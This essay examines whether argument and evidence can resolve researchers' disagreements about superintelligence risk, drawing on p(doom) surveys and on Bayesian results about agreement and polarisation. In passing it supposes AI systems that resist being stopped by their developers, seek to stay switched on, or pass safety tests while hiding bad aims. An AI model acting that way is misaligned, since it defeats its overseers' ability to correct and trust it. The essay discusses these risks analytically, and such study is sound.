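# Can debate about superintelligence settle disagreements between researchers who start from different assumptions?

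## What the researchers disagree about and what would count as settling it

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in every cognitive domain. No such system exists, but researchers have argued for decades about whether somebody will build one, how soon, and whether people would keep control of it. The worst outcome they discuss is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. Many of them now sum up their position as p(doom), the probability they give to AI causing such a catastrophe.

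Estimates of the chance of doom from AI cover almost the whole range from 0 to 100%. Scribner reports in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) that Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, has put it at 99.99%. Yann LeCun, the founder of the company AMI Labs, regards any figure as a wild guess but thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, has said 10 to 25%, and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, 10 to 20%. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade was greater than 10%.

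Less famous researchers are just as divided. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed published AI researchers since 2016, and its latest round, with 1,580 respondents, dates from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article on the survey, reports that their median probability for extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power was 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. A quarter gave 25% or more. The results also depend heavily on who answers. When the organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience a similar question, the median answer was between 40 and 60%, compared with 5% among AI researchers in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap partly to the fact that people who already worry about AI go to events about AI risk.

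Much of the argument behind these numbers goes back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual task would also outdo them at designing machines, and so could design a better successor. This is now called recursive self-improvement, and its gains may compound because each improvement can make the AI better at improving AI. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a system from 2025, already does something similar on a small scale by proposing and testing changes to itself, including changes that make it better at making further changes. But *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that such results do not by themselves demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence.

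How fast the gains compound determines how takeoff unfolds, takeoff being the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Some researchers expect it to take days or weeks inside a single project, while others expect it to take many years and involve many competing firms. The speed matters for alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers or users intend. Developers who get alignment slightly wrong can notice and repair the fault if takeoff is slow, but in a fast takeoff they may not have time, and the faulty system may be capable enough to stop them.

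For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. The interviewees agreed that recursive improvement is possible but disagreed about when it would happen and how to govern it. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. The academics doubted explosive growth more than the interviewees at the leading companies did.

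### Why the predictions are hard to test

Insurers can estimate the probability of a fire from records of past fires, but there are no past superintelligences to count. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026, first published in 2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object that p(doom) estimates have no validated model or method behind them, and that expressing intuition as a number makes it look like measurement. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, says more bluntly that people make up a number. Hinton, who has given such a number himself, described these estimates to CNN as "just making a wild guess".

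Superintelligence has no precedent, so people reason from whatever they think AI most resembles. Someone who compares it to electricity and the steam engine finds a history of slow adoption, accidents and eventual safety standards, while someone who compares it to the arrival of a more capable species finds a history of displaced rivals. Each inference is reasonable given its comparison, but nobody can tell from the past cases which comparison fits AI.

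Researchers also disagree about dates, and their forecasts depend on how the question is worded. In the AI Impacts survey, the median researcher gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. The survey also asked when every occupation would be automatable, which sounds like nearly the same event, but the date given was 2098, 56 years later and too late for most of the respondents to check.

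Waiting to see what happens is a weak test. If we treat Hubinger's figure as exactly 10% for the decade and a rival's as 0%, then the rival gives a decade without extinction a probability of 1 and Hubinger gives it 0.9. The likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another, is 1/0.9, or about 1.1, so surviving the decade would give people little reason to change sides. It would be much stronger evidence against a forecast of 99.99%, but only if that forecast had a deadline, and Yampolskiy's, as Scribner reports it, has none. Extinction within the decade would be overwhelming evidence, but nobody would be alive to use it.

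This last difficulty is worse in some scenarios than in others. A slow takeoff would produce smaller failures on the way that people could learn from, while a sudden one might produce no warning that anybody recognised in time. So the two camps disagree about the future and about how much they can learn about it from present evidence, which makes the dispute harder to settle than an ordinary disagreement over a forecast.

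### Four kinds of disagreement

Definitional disagreements are about what words mean, and they are easy to miss in this field. Some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) questioned 272 experts over three rounds, and they gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10% chance of "catastrophic" outcomes by 2030. That looks similar to Hubinger's number, but the study's definition of "catastrophic" requires only a million deaths or a loss of 100 billion dollars, and a single bad hurricane can cost that much.

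Researchers who share a definition can still disagree about the facts, present or future. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews gave 103 AI researchers a definition of artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22% thought such a system already existed, while 52% thought it still needed a fundamental breakthrough. The poll is small, but the researchers disagreed about the present, where evidence should be easiest to get.

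Causal disagreements are about what leads to what, such as whether training a system to behave well gives it good aims or only teaches it to look as if it had them. Moral disagreements are about what is worth wanting, such as how much delay to new medicines a given reduction in risk would justify. Telling the types of disagreement apart matters because they have different remedies. Translating between the two sides' terms can resolve a disagreement over words, data can settle a factual one, and research and well-chosen tests can narrow a causal one. These methods do little to resolve a moral disagreement, which calls for negotiation.

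*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) examines which kind is most common, using transcripts of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews with many prominent AI researchers and executives. The first version, from December 2025, used the four kinds above. The September 2026 revision divides factual premises into present facts and forecasts, and calls moral premises "evaluative". Two language models independently broke each guest's remarks into conclusions and the premises supporting them, including unspoken premises, and a third model reconciled the results. The models identified 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic and 106 pessimistic. They compared every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, and judged that 82% of the 9,182 pairs were contradictory. For those pairs, they looked for the root of the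 contradiction, meaning a clash of premises that would remain even if the speakers resolved every other clash.

| Kind of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Two-thirds of the root disagreements are about mechanisms or what will happen. Present facts are the most common kind of premise, but they account for only about a fifth of the root disagreements, half the share expected from their frequency. Definitions make up the small remainder of each column.

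LeCun and Yampolskiy are a good example. Both treat extinction as unacceptable, and they agree about the current state of the technology. They disagree about whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, and whether many well-behaved AI systems could make one system's failure recoverable. They also disagree about which comparison class applies. LeCun points out that countermeasures have followed every earlier technological breakthrough, and Yampolskiy replies that this history does not apply to a disaster that allows no second attempt.

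The result deserves some trust, with reservations. One host chose the podcast guests, and people may not give their real reasons on air. Speakers left 42.5% of their evaluative premises unstated, so the models had to reconstruct much of the moral content and could have missed some. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but this checks only the extraction, not the later step of deciding where two arguments conflict. The best independent support comes from a 2023 project in which opposing experts argued for months, which also traced the disagreement to forecasts and causal models.

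Even if the finding is right, a causal claim may not be testable soon. Researchers can only run experiments on the systems they have, and they disagree about whether those systems behave as a superintelligence would.

### Does one side simply know less?

A simpler explanation for the divide is that the sceptics may never have encountered the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, investigated this by surveying 111 AI experts, about two-thirds of them academics. The survey asked about "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Only 21% said they knew the term well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name.

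The better people knew the term, the less they agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated (a correlation of −0.23). Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. The answers also formed two clusters, one in which people saw AI as a controllable tool and another in which they saw it as an uncontrollable agent. These look like worldviews, meaning sets of assumptions, concepts and ways of interpreting evidence that support one another.

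Field suggests that some scepticism stems from unfamiliarity more than from disagreement with the arguments, but the correlation between familiarity and concern cannot show this. It is weak, accounting for about 5% of the variation in answers. The influence could also run the other way, since worried people read about what worries them, and people who find the first argument poor don't go on to learn the terms. Profession complicates the comparison further, because safety researchers know the terms from their job, and many took the job because they were worried. People who know the terms of astrology are presumably more likely to believe in it, so even proof that knowledge increases concern would not show that the concern is justified.

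In one part of the survey, Field tested cause and effect by randomly assigning participants a short reading, either one of three warnings about technology or a magazine article that did not discuss existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but too little to distinguish from chance. With 87 people split among four readings, each taking less than five minutes, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Still, it does not support the hope that explaining the argument to sceptics will change their minds.

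### Five meanings of "resolved"

Suppose two researchers argue for a month and then announce that they have resolved their disagreement. They could mean any of five things.

1. They now hold the same credence, the probability a person assigns to a claim. This is the strictest sense. Convergence, a movement of their credences towards each other, is the partial version.

2. They agree on conditional claims. Let S be the arrival of superintelligence by 2050 and C a catastrophe that only superintelligence could cause, so that P(C) = P(S) × P(C given S). If both put P(C given S) at 40%, but one thinks S 90% likely and the other 5%, their overall figures are 36% and 2%. They look like opponents, yet they agree about the danger and differ only about the timetable.

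3. They agree on what would change each of their minds. A question whose answer would do so is a crux. LeCun and Yampolskiy might accept that a good deal hangs on whether capability arrives gradually, without either of them budging on the answer.

4. They agree on near-term predictions. This is a mixed blessing, because two people who expect the same next five years will learn nothing from those years about which of them is right. Open disagreement is more useful here. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven celebrated problems in mathematics, by 2040, and another quarter gave only 30%, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). AI has since helped to solve one of the seven, so the more confident group had the better of it. The result bears on extinction only for those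 who had said beforehand that it would.

5. They agree on what to do. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development deliberately. One signatory's comment dwells on cyberattacks, another's on a coming intelligence explosion. A person at 2% and a person at 60% can both want working brakes.

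Two researchers can reach any of these without the others. Even if both put the risk at 10%, one may be worried about terrorists with AI-designed viruses and the other about systems that escape control, in which case they will want different laws.

People can also agree and be wrong. They may defer to the same admired colleague, or those who disagree may have stopped taking part. The AI Impacts surveys are a mild example. The median forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2059 in the 2022 survey, so the field's view looked settled. In 2023 the median was 2047. Nobody yet knows which date is closest to the truth, but six years of stable forecasts weren't evidence that researchers had found it.

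## When argument and evidence should bring people to agree

Probability theory has an exact rule for changing a credence when evidence arrives. The rule, named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A credence of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. To update, a person multiplies:

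new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a worried researcher puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 20% and a sceptic puts it at 0.12%, roughly where the two camps stood in a project run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Their odds are 0.25 and 0.0012, about 208 times apart. Both then see evidence that they consider 1,000 times more likely if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. The worried researcher's odds rise to 250, or a probability of 99.6%, and the sceptic's rise to 1.2, or about 55%. Their odds are still 208 times apart because both were multiplied by 1,000. Any other observation would also leave that ratio unchanged, as long as they agreed on its likelihood ratio.

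Measured in percentage points, the gap between the two has grown from 20 to 45. A second observation of the same strength would take the worried researcher to 99.9996% and the sceptic to 99.92%, so they would practically agree. Evidence that both read the same way therefore closes the gap only by pushing both towards certainty. Weaker evidence does the same more slowly. After eight independent observations, each twice as probable if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not, the sceptic would reach 24%, a little above where the worried researcher began, but the worried researcher would by then be at 98%.

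Bayes' rule is less helpful for understanding argument. It describes a reasoner who has already worked out every consequence of her beliefs, so pointing one out couldn't persuade her. But real people overlook things, and an argument can alert them to a possibility they hadn't considered or convince them that they misjudged a likelihood ratio. The factor of 208 can then shrink without any new observation.

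### The same prior, different information

Sometimes two people disagree only because they have seen different evidence. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior, and their credences in a claim are common knowledge, then those credences are equal. Common knowledge is a demanding condition because both people must know the two credences, each must know that the other knows them, each must know that the other knows that, and so on without end.

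A version of Aumann's example shows why the condition matters. Somebody hides a ball under one of four cups, each equally likely, and Ann and Bob each estimate the probability that it is under an end cup, 1 or 4. Ann learns whether the ball is under one of the first two cups or one of the last two, and Bob learns only whether it is under cup 4. The ball is under cup 1. Ann knows it is under 1 or 2, so her estimate is 1/2. Bob knows it is under 1, 2 or 3, so his is 1/3.

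Ann can work out Bob's credence because she knows the ball is in the left half, so it cannot be under cup 4. Bob can work out Ann's because it would be 1/2 whichever half she had seen. Each therefore knows the other's credence, and they still disagree. But their credences are not common knowledge. Bob cannot rule out that the ball is under cup 3, and in that case Ann would not know whether his credence was 1/3 or 1.

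Bob now announces his estimate of 1/3, which rules out cup 4 for both of them. Ann then repeats her earlier estimate of 1/2. If the ball had been under cup 3, she would have said zero, so Bob rules out that cup too and raises his estimate to 1/2.

The proof starts with P, the set of possibilities left open by everything that is common knowledge between Ann and Bob. Ann's private information divides P into smaller parts. Because her credence is common knowledge, it must be the same in every part, so it equals the probability of the claim across P. Bob's information divides P differently, but the same reasoning applies to him, so his credence equals that probability too.

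A credence doesn't show how much evidence it is based on, which is one reason that real conversations need more than two sentences. In another of Aumann's examples, two people start by treating every possible bias of a coin as equally likely. If one then sees a single head and the other a single tail, their credences that the next toss will be heads are 2/3 and 1/3. But a person who has seen three heads and a tail also has a credence of 2/3. If her partner has seen only one tail, their pooled evidence supports 4/7, or about 57%, and splitting the difference at 50% would give his single toss too much weight.

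Aumann's theorem describes the point at which people have nothing left to learn from each other's credences. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) shows how they reach that point. If two people with a common prior and a finite set of possibilities take turns announcing their credences and updating on what they hear, they must eventually agree. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis also constructed cases in which both people repeat the same conflicting credences for any chosen number of rounds before agreeing in the next.

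*Rational Dialogues* (2023) proves that almost any finite sequence of announced credences could come from two perfectly rational people with a common prior. The only exception is a dialogue in which one person claims certainty and the other doesn't immediately agree. For example, two rational people could both say 1/4 four times in a row and then both jump to 3/4. A reader of a long, repetitive debate therefore cannot prove from the transcript that either side is irrational. But the proof assumes whatever background information would make the dialogue rational, so it shows only that a rational explanation is possible, and that explanation may be very unlikely.

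Agreement reached in this way can also leave out most of what the two people know. Suppose each privately tosses a fair coin, and the question is whether the coins match. Both put the probability at 1/2, and this is common knowledge, so they already agree in the sense of Aumann's theorem. If they told each other what they had seen, they would know the answer. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that such cases are rare in their model, but *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists the conditions under which the agreed estimate is approximately correct as an open question.

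### Is talking too slow?

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suspected that the theorem fails in practice because the conversation would take too long, but he proved the opposite in *The Complexity of Agreement*. Two people with a common prior need at most 1/(δε²) messages to bring their credences within ε of each other with a probability of at least 1 − δ, however much they know and however complicated the subject. For example, they need at most 64 messages to get within 25 percentage points of each other with a probability of 75%.

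Each message exchanged during a serious disagreement carries information. Aaronson tracks the average of the square of a person's credence, which rises as the person becomes better informed. As long as two people disagree by more than ε with probability greater than δ, every message raises this quantity by more than δε². It can never exceed 1, so disagreement of this size must end within 1/(δε²) messages. Messages as crude as "high", "medium" and "low" can replace precise numbers, though the bound is then larger by a constant factor.

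Aaronson also describes a test people can apply to their own arguments. Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5%, and Alice puts it at 90%. If they are Bayesians with a common prior, then after telling Bob her number, Alice should expect his next estimate to be 90% on average. It might be 85% or 95%, depending on what else he knows, but she cannot expect it to stay below hers. People who argue about AI, however, can usually predict beforehand whose estimate will still be higher at the end.

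So lack of time is a poor explanation for lasting disagreement, and Aaronson concludes that the common prior is the questionable assumption. Later work supports this. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) allows the parties to start with different priors and has them build a common one first. That takes extra messages, and their number grows with the number of possible states of the world the parties must distinguish, which is enormous for a question about the future of civilisation. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) presents efficient procedures that make no assumption about the underlying probability distribution, but they still require the parties to respond to each other in a disciplined way.

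The other assumptions are also doubtful. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, point out that it is hard to make honest credences common knowledge, and that people often still disagree after sharing all the obvious facts. Aumann noticed that people who respect each other's intelligence may still suspect each other of systematic bias. A researcher who thinks that her opponent's salary or fondness for science fiction affects his estimate will not assume that it reflects only what he knows.

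### Where do different priors come from?

Bayes' rule doesn't tell anyone which prior to start from, but the economist Robin Hanson argues that two people with different priors still have something to explain. In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, Hanson (2006) imagines two astronomers who have the same data, one of whom believes that the universe is finite and the other that it is infinite. They attribute the difference to their priors. Hanson asks each of them why he got that prior and his colleague got the other one.

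To make the question precise, he adds a "pre-prior", a person's credences about the world and about who will end up with which prior. He requires that when a person conditions her pre-prior on the priors people actually received, she gets back her own prior. It follows that she must regard her own prior as a guide to the truth, and everyone else's as informative only so far as it varies with hers. If she thinks the universe would have been just as likely to be finite had the two astronomers swapped priors, then they must have the same prior about whether it is finite.

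This is hard to reconcile with what we know about how people come to differ. If genes for optimism exist, siblings inherit them at random, and are no more likely to inherit them in worlds where things will go well. In a later essay, *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, Hanson compares the situation to learning that somebody has just put a probe into your brain and changed your prior at random, in which case you would probably want to change it back.

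Aaronson had seen an earlier version of the argument and was unconvinced. He accepts that some priors are more rational than others but denies that only one is rational, and he thinks working out what you would believe with someone else's prior is very different from adopting that prior. His example is Shakespeare's Julius Caesar, who refuses to think himself in danger because a Caesar who thought so would be a different person. This explains why people keep their priors, but it does little to show that they should, since Caesar was in fact in danger.

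Hanson's argument leaves people a lot of freedom, because it gives them a reason to share a prior without identifying which one, and it applies only to beliefs that precede all experience. A researcher whose pessimism comes from twenty years of watching software fail has evidence, even if she can't put it into words, so her disagreement with other researchers comes from a difference in information. Still, anybody who ends an argument about superintelligence with "we just have different priors" should explain why her own priors deserve more trust.

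### When shared evidence overwhelms the starting point

Aumann's theorem concerns people who share a prior but have different information. Researchers who read the same papers and test the same models are closer to the case that the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins analysed in 1962. Their theorem concerns people with different priors and common information, as QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* points out.

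A coin that comes up heads either 60% or 40% of the time illustrates this. Each head multiplies the odds of the 60% hypothesis by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. Two people start by giving that hypothesis probabilities of 20% and 0.12%, as before. After 20 more heads than tails, they are at 99.9% and 80%. After 30 more, which takes about 150 tosses if the coin favours heads, they are at 99.998% and 99.6%. Their odds still differ by a factor of 208, but the evidence has multiplied both people's odds by almost 200,000, so their starting points hardly matter.

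Blackwell and Dubins proved a much more general version. According to the summary in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"* (Miller and Sanchirico, 1996), people's opinions about the future converge if they agree on which events are possible. The theorem still applies if one person thinks an event is 99% likely and the other thinks it is 1% likely. It may not apply if one of them gives the event a probability of exactly zero, because odds of zero stay at zero whatever they are multiplied by.

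The philosophers Nielsen and Stewart argue in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* that the condition assumes a good deal of agreement at the outset and that rationality does not require people to meet it. When there are infinitely many possibilities to consider, people must give some of them a probability of zero, and they may not choose the same ones. The theorem also guarantees only that each person will be certain in advance that their opinions will merge, not that they actually will. And it describes an unlimited stream of evidence that eventually settles every question, whereas researchers arguing about superintelligence have a finite amount of evidence about other systems.

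Even unlimited evidence may not bring people to agree if they are unsure how to interpret it. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) models two people who watch the same endless series of signals to learn whether the true state is A or B. Each believes the signals are almost certainly informative but allows a tiny chance that they are worthless. They also disagree slightly about how often an informative signal should point to A.

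In one example, Ann starts with a credence of 1/3 in state A and expects 70% of the signals to point to A if it is true. Bob starts at 2/3 and expects 75%. Over the long run, exactly 70% of the signals point to A. This matches Ann's prediction, so she becomes almost certain of A. That frequency is nearly impossible under Bob's account of the signals, so he concludes that they carry no information about A and stays at 2/3. In this model, with these priors, the two remain at least 1/3 apart whatever the signals are. Both can foresee this, and each expects to learn the truth while the other fails to.

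Bob's error, if it is one, was tiny, which is why the paper calls agreement "fragile". But whether the result holds depends on how quickly people's doubts fall off as the signals depart from their expectations. If the doubts follow a normal distribution, for instance, a little uncertainty leaves only a little disagreement. Even where the result holds, people's opinions may move close together for a long time before finer details of the evidence make them diverge.

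In AI research, the uncertainty about signals is not tiny. Suppose a model passes every safety test its developers can devise. One researcher treats each pass as a sign that the model has good aims, while another thinks a capable enough model with bad aims would also pass. They can agree on the test results, and even predict the same results for next year's tests, but still disagree as much as before about what the model would do if nobody could stop it.

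### When the same evidence drives people apart

Shared evidence can push people further apart. In an example from Nielsen and Stewart, two polling experts consider an election with four candidates, two from each party.

| Winner | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 (party X) | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Candidate 2 (party X) | 1/4 | 1/12 |
| Candidate 3 (party Y) | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Candidate 4 (party Y) | 1/4 | 1/6 |

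Expert 1 gives party X a 5/12 chance of winning, and expert 2 gives it 7/12. Then they learn that candidates 1 and 3 have won their parties' primaries. Expert 1 thinks party X has picked its weaker candidate and drops to 1/3. Expert 2 thinks it has picked its stronger one and rises to 2/3. Their credences have moved further apart, though neither expert has made a mistake. This divergence happens whenever the observation has a likelihood ratio below 1 for the person with the lower credence and above 1 for the other.

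People who start out agreeing about a claim can also end up disagreeing after seeing the same evidence. In a second example, the claim is that a coin toss will match an unrelated event, landing heads if the event happens and tails if it doesn't. Two people both consider the coin fair, so both give the claim a credence of 1/2. After they watch the toss, one gives the claim a credence of 0.1 and the other 0.9. They had disagreed about the event all along, but this didn't affect their credences in the claim until they saw how the coin landed.

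Psychologists have long seen people polarise like this and have usually called it irrational. In a well-known experiment from 1979, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same mixed set of studies on whether it deters crime, and both sides became more confident. Nielsen and Stewart show that growing further apart doesn't by itself prove that anyone reasoned badly, though they don't show that the participants in that experiment were rational.

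Much of this happens because researchers can't test a theory alone. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that a prediction always relies on a group of assumptions, such as how the instruments work, so when a prediction fails, a physicist learns that something in the group is wrong but not what. In 1951 the philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the point to all our knowledge and held that a person can keep any statement by changing enough others. Philosophers now call this the Duhem-Quine problem.

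For example, suppose a theory and a side assumption together guarantee a certain result, and the result has an even chance if either is false. Ann gives the theory a 90% probability and the side assumption 60%, while Bob gives the theory 60% and the side assumption 90%. Both treat the two as independent. If the result fails to appear, Ann's credence in the theory drops only to 78%, because she mostly blames the side assumption, while Bob's drops to 13%. The gap between them grows from 30 points to 65.

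Acemoglu and his colleagues give an example where blaming the side assumption is clearly right. Inspectors who find nuclear residue at three sites in a country have strong evidence of a secret weapons programme. But if they find it in every building, they should start to suspect their instruments.

In the nineteenth century, astronomers twice tried to rescue Newton's theory from a failed prediction by proposing an unseen planet. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, they calculated where such a planet should be, looked there and found Neptune. When Mercury strayed too, they proposed a planet called Vulcan, which does not exist. Einstein's theory of gravity eventually explained the discrepancy. Nobody could have told the good rescue from the bad one by its logic. The Neptune proposal was different because it committed astronomers to a new prediction that could be checked, and the prediction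 came true.

### What should you do when an equal disagrees?

Philosophers have also asked whether another person's disagreement is itself evidence. They focus on epistemic peers, people who are as well informed about the matter as you are and as good at thinking about it.

In David Christensen's best-known example, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out each diner's share of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. Neither should insist on being right, because each knows that one of them has made a mistake and has no independent reason to think it was the other. Christensen generalises this into a requirement of independence. When you assess how likely it is that your opponent made the mistake, you should set aside the reasoning in dispute, because relying on it would assume that your answer is right.

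Adam Elga defended a similar position, the equal weight view, in 2007. He argues that you should give a peer's opinion as much weight as your own, because always favouring your own side, even slightly, would have an absurd result. After enough disagreements, you could conclude that you had been right more often than your peer and were therefore the better judge, without ever having checked an answer.

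Giving two researchers' estimates equal weight can produce different numbers, depending on how the estimates are averaged. The ordinary average of 20% and 0.12% is 10%. If the researchers instead average their odds by multiplying them together and taking the square root, they get 1.7%. Both methods treat the two researchers identically, but the first answer is about six times the second.

Thomas Kelly objects that the view leaves out the original evidence. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 20%, and two peers misjudge it, arriving at 70% and 90%. Splitting the difference would put them both at 80%, and it would be odd to call that reasonable just because they reached it fairly. If instead one of them read the evidence correctly, she has good grounds for her credence while he has poor grounds for his, so it is unclear why both should move equally far. In 2005 Kelly argued that a person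 who reasoned well need not change her credence because a peer disagrees. By 2010 he had softened this position and held that a reasonable credence depends on all the evidence, including the original evidence and the fact that a peer reads it differently.

The obvious reply is that a person who reasoned badly also feels that she reasoned well. "Hold firm if you are right" is correct advice, but it doesn't help someone who cannot tell whether she is right. Defenders of equal weight can also grant Kelly's first case, since responding correctly to disagreement doesn't repair a bad response to the earlier evidence. Nielsen and Stewart raise a different problem. If two rational people can see the same evidence and disagree without either making a mistake, it isn't clear why disagreement should lower anyone's confidence.

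Another problem is that the equal weight view seems to oblige anyone who holds it to become less confident in it, since many able philosophers reject it. Elga answers that a rule for handling disagreement must not apply to disagreements about itself, because it would then sometimes recommend following a conflicting rule, and its instructions would be inconsistent. To critics this looks like special pleading.

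The equal weight view seems right about restaurant bills only because the friends have been equally good at sums in the past. Elga thinks disputes such as the one over abortion are different, because the two sides also disagree about souls, rights and much else. Each side therefore thinks the other is wrong about a whole range of related matters, and has no reason to count the other as a peer. A worried researcher and a sceptic could each say the same about their dispute over superintelligence. They disagree about how to use historical comparisons, how far to trust theoretical arguments and how to interpret laboratory results, so each can fully accept the equal weight view without changing their mind.

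### Disagreement about what counts as a reason

A disagreement this broad may be what the philosopher Robert Fogelin called a deep disagreement. He argued in a 1985 article that people can argue productively only when they share background beliefs and ways of settling questions. In a deep disagreement, those beliefs and methods are in dispute, so the parties disagree about what would count as a good reason. Fogelin thought argument could not resolve such disputes, though other kinds of persuasion might. He gave abortion as an example, because the two sides can agree about all the biology and still be unable to reach a common view of the foetus's moral status through argument.

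Andrew Lugg answered a year later that people create common ground in practice, whereas Fogelin had treated it as something they either have or lack when they start. They can set the main question aside, look for smaller points on which they agree, invent a compromise position or do further research together, and Lugg counts all of this as reasoning. Richard Feldman replies that a disagreement can be resolved rationally without either side winning. If neither can show that its starting assumptions are better supported, both may have reason to suspend judgement, and they would then agree.

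Feldman's solution works less well when people have to act. A government that suspends judgement about superintelligence still has to decide whether to regulate it. Lugg's solution is more promising, but he has to show that small agreements add up to large ones, and they may not.

Koçak and colleagues traced most of the root disagreements about AI to forecasts and causal claims. This suggests that the dispute about AI is shallower than the one about abortion, since both sides accept that evidence could in principle settle a causal claim. But people who agree that a question is causal can still disagree about the standard of proof. If one researcher will accept only a track record of successful predictions and another accepts a chain of plausible reasoning, what looks like an ordinary disagreement about facts includes a deep disagreement about method.

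### Philosophy's own record

Philosophers offer a useful comparison because they have argued carefully and at length about questions that experiments don't settle. In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2015), David Chalmers claims that they have not largely converged on the truth about the big questions, such as whether we have free will or how the mind relates to the body. He accepts that they have made progress by drawing better distinctions, finding new arguments and settling many smaller questions.

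Chalmers's evidence is a survey that he and David Bourget ran in 2009, in which 931 philosophers, mostly from leading departments, answered 30 questions. More than 80% accepted or leaned towards the same answer on only one question, agreeing that the external world exists and we can know about it. On three others, more than 70% favoured the same answer. Chalmers then uses the level of agreement to limit how many philosophers can be right. If 57% hold one view and the rest are divided or undecided, at most 57% have the right answer.

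Bourget and Chalmers repeated the survey in 2020 with 1,785 respondents and many more questions.

| Position | 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| The external world exists and is knowable | 81.6% | 79.5% |
| God does not exist | 72.8% | 66.9% |
| Free will is compatible with determinism | 59.1% | 59.2% |
| The mind is physical | 56.5% | 51.9% |
| There are moral facts | 56.4% | 62.1% |

The second survey included a broader group of philosophers, so the small changes may reflect who answered. Even so, if philosophers were converging on answers, the results would have changed more in eleven years.

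Chalmers's explanation is about how arguments work. Mathematicians start from premises that everybody accepts, and physicists can often appeal to an observation. A philosopher whose opponent presents a valid argument can nearly always reject one of the premises, though doing so makes the philosopher's position somewhat less plausible. The opponent then defends the premise with another argument, and the philosopher can reject a premise of that one too. The result is a more sophisticated disagreement, in which both sides know exactly which premise divides them and how much less plausible a position becomes by rejecting it.

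One objection is that philosophy looks unresolved because the fields that succeeded are no longer called philosophy. Physics and psychology once belonged to it, and each became a science when people learned how to answer its questions. This objection is partly right, but it doesn't help anyone who is stuck on one of the remaining questions.

The 2009 survey also found that about 70% of specialists in the philosophy of religion were theists, compared with about 15% of philosophers overall. As with Field's survey on AI safety, the correlation cannot show whether the arguments persuaded the specialists or whether they chose the subject because they already believed in God.

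### What to expect from debates about superintelligence

If researchers disagreed mainly because they had different information, a few dozen honest exchanges should bring most pairs fairly close to agreement, and neither person should be able to predict which way the other would move. A disagreement that both can predict suggests different priors or a lack of trust. In that case, Hanson's argument leads us to expect a second dispute about the source of the first, with each side attributing the other's views to temperament, money or social circle.

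Blackwell and Dubins's result gives us reason to expect agreement soonest on questions that repeat, such as how quickly test scores rise or how often models disobey instructions. But the first superintelligence will arrive at most once. Evidence from the repeated questions can bring people closer to agreement about superintelligence only if they agree on how the two are connected, and work by Acemoglu and his colleagues suggests that small doubts about the connection can be enough to keep them apart. It would help if both sides wrote down their likelihood ratios before seeing the evidence, because they would at least find out whether a given result would bring them together or polarise them.

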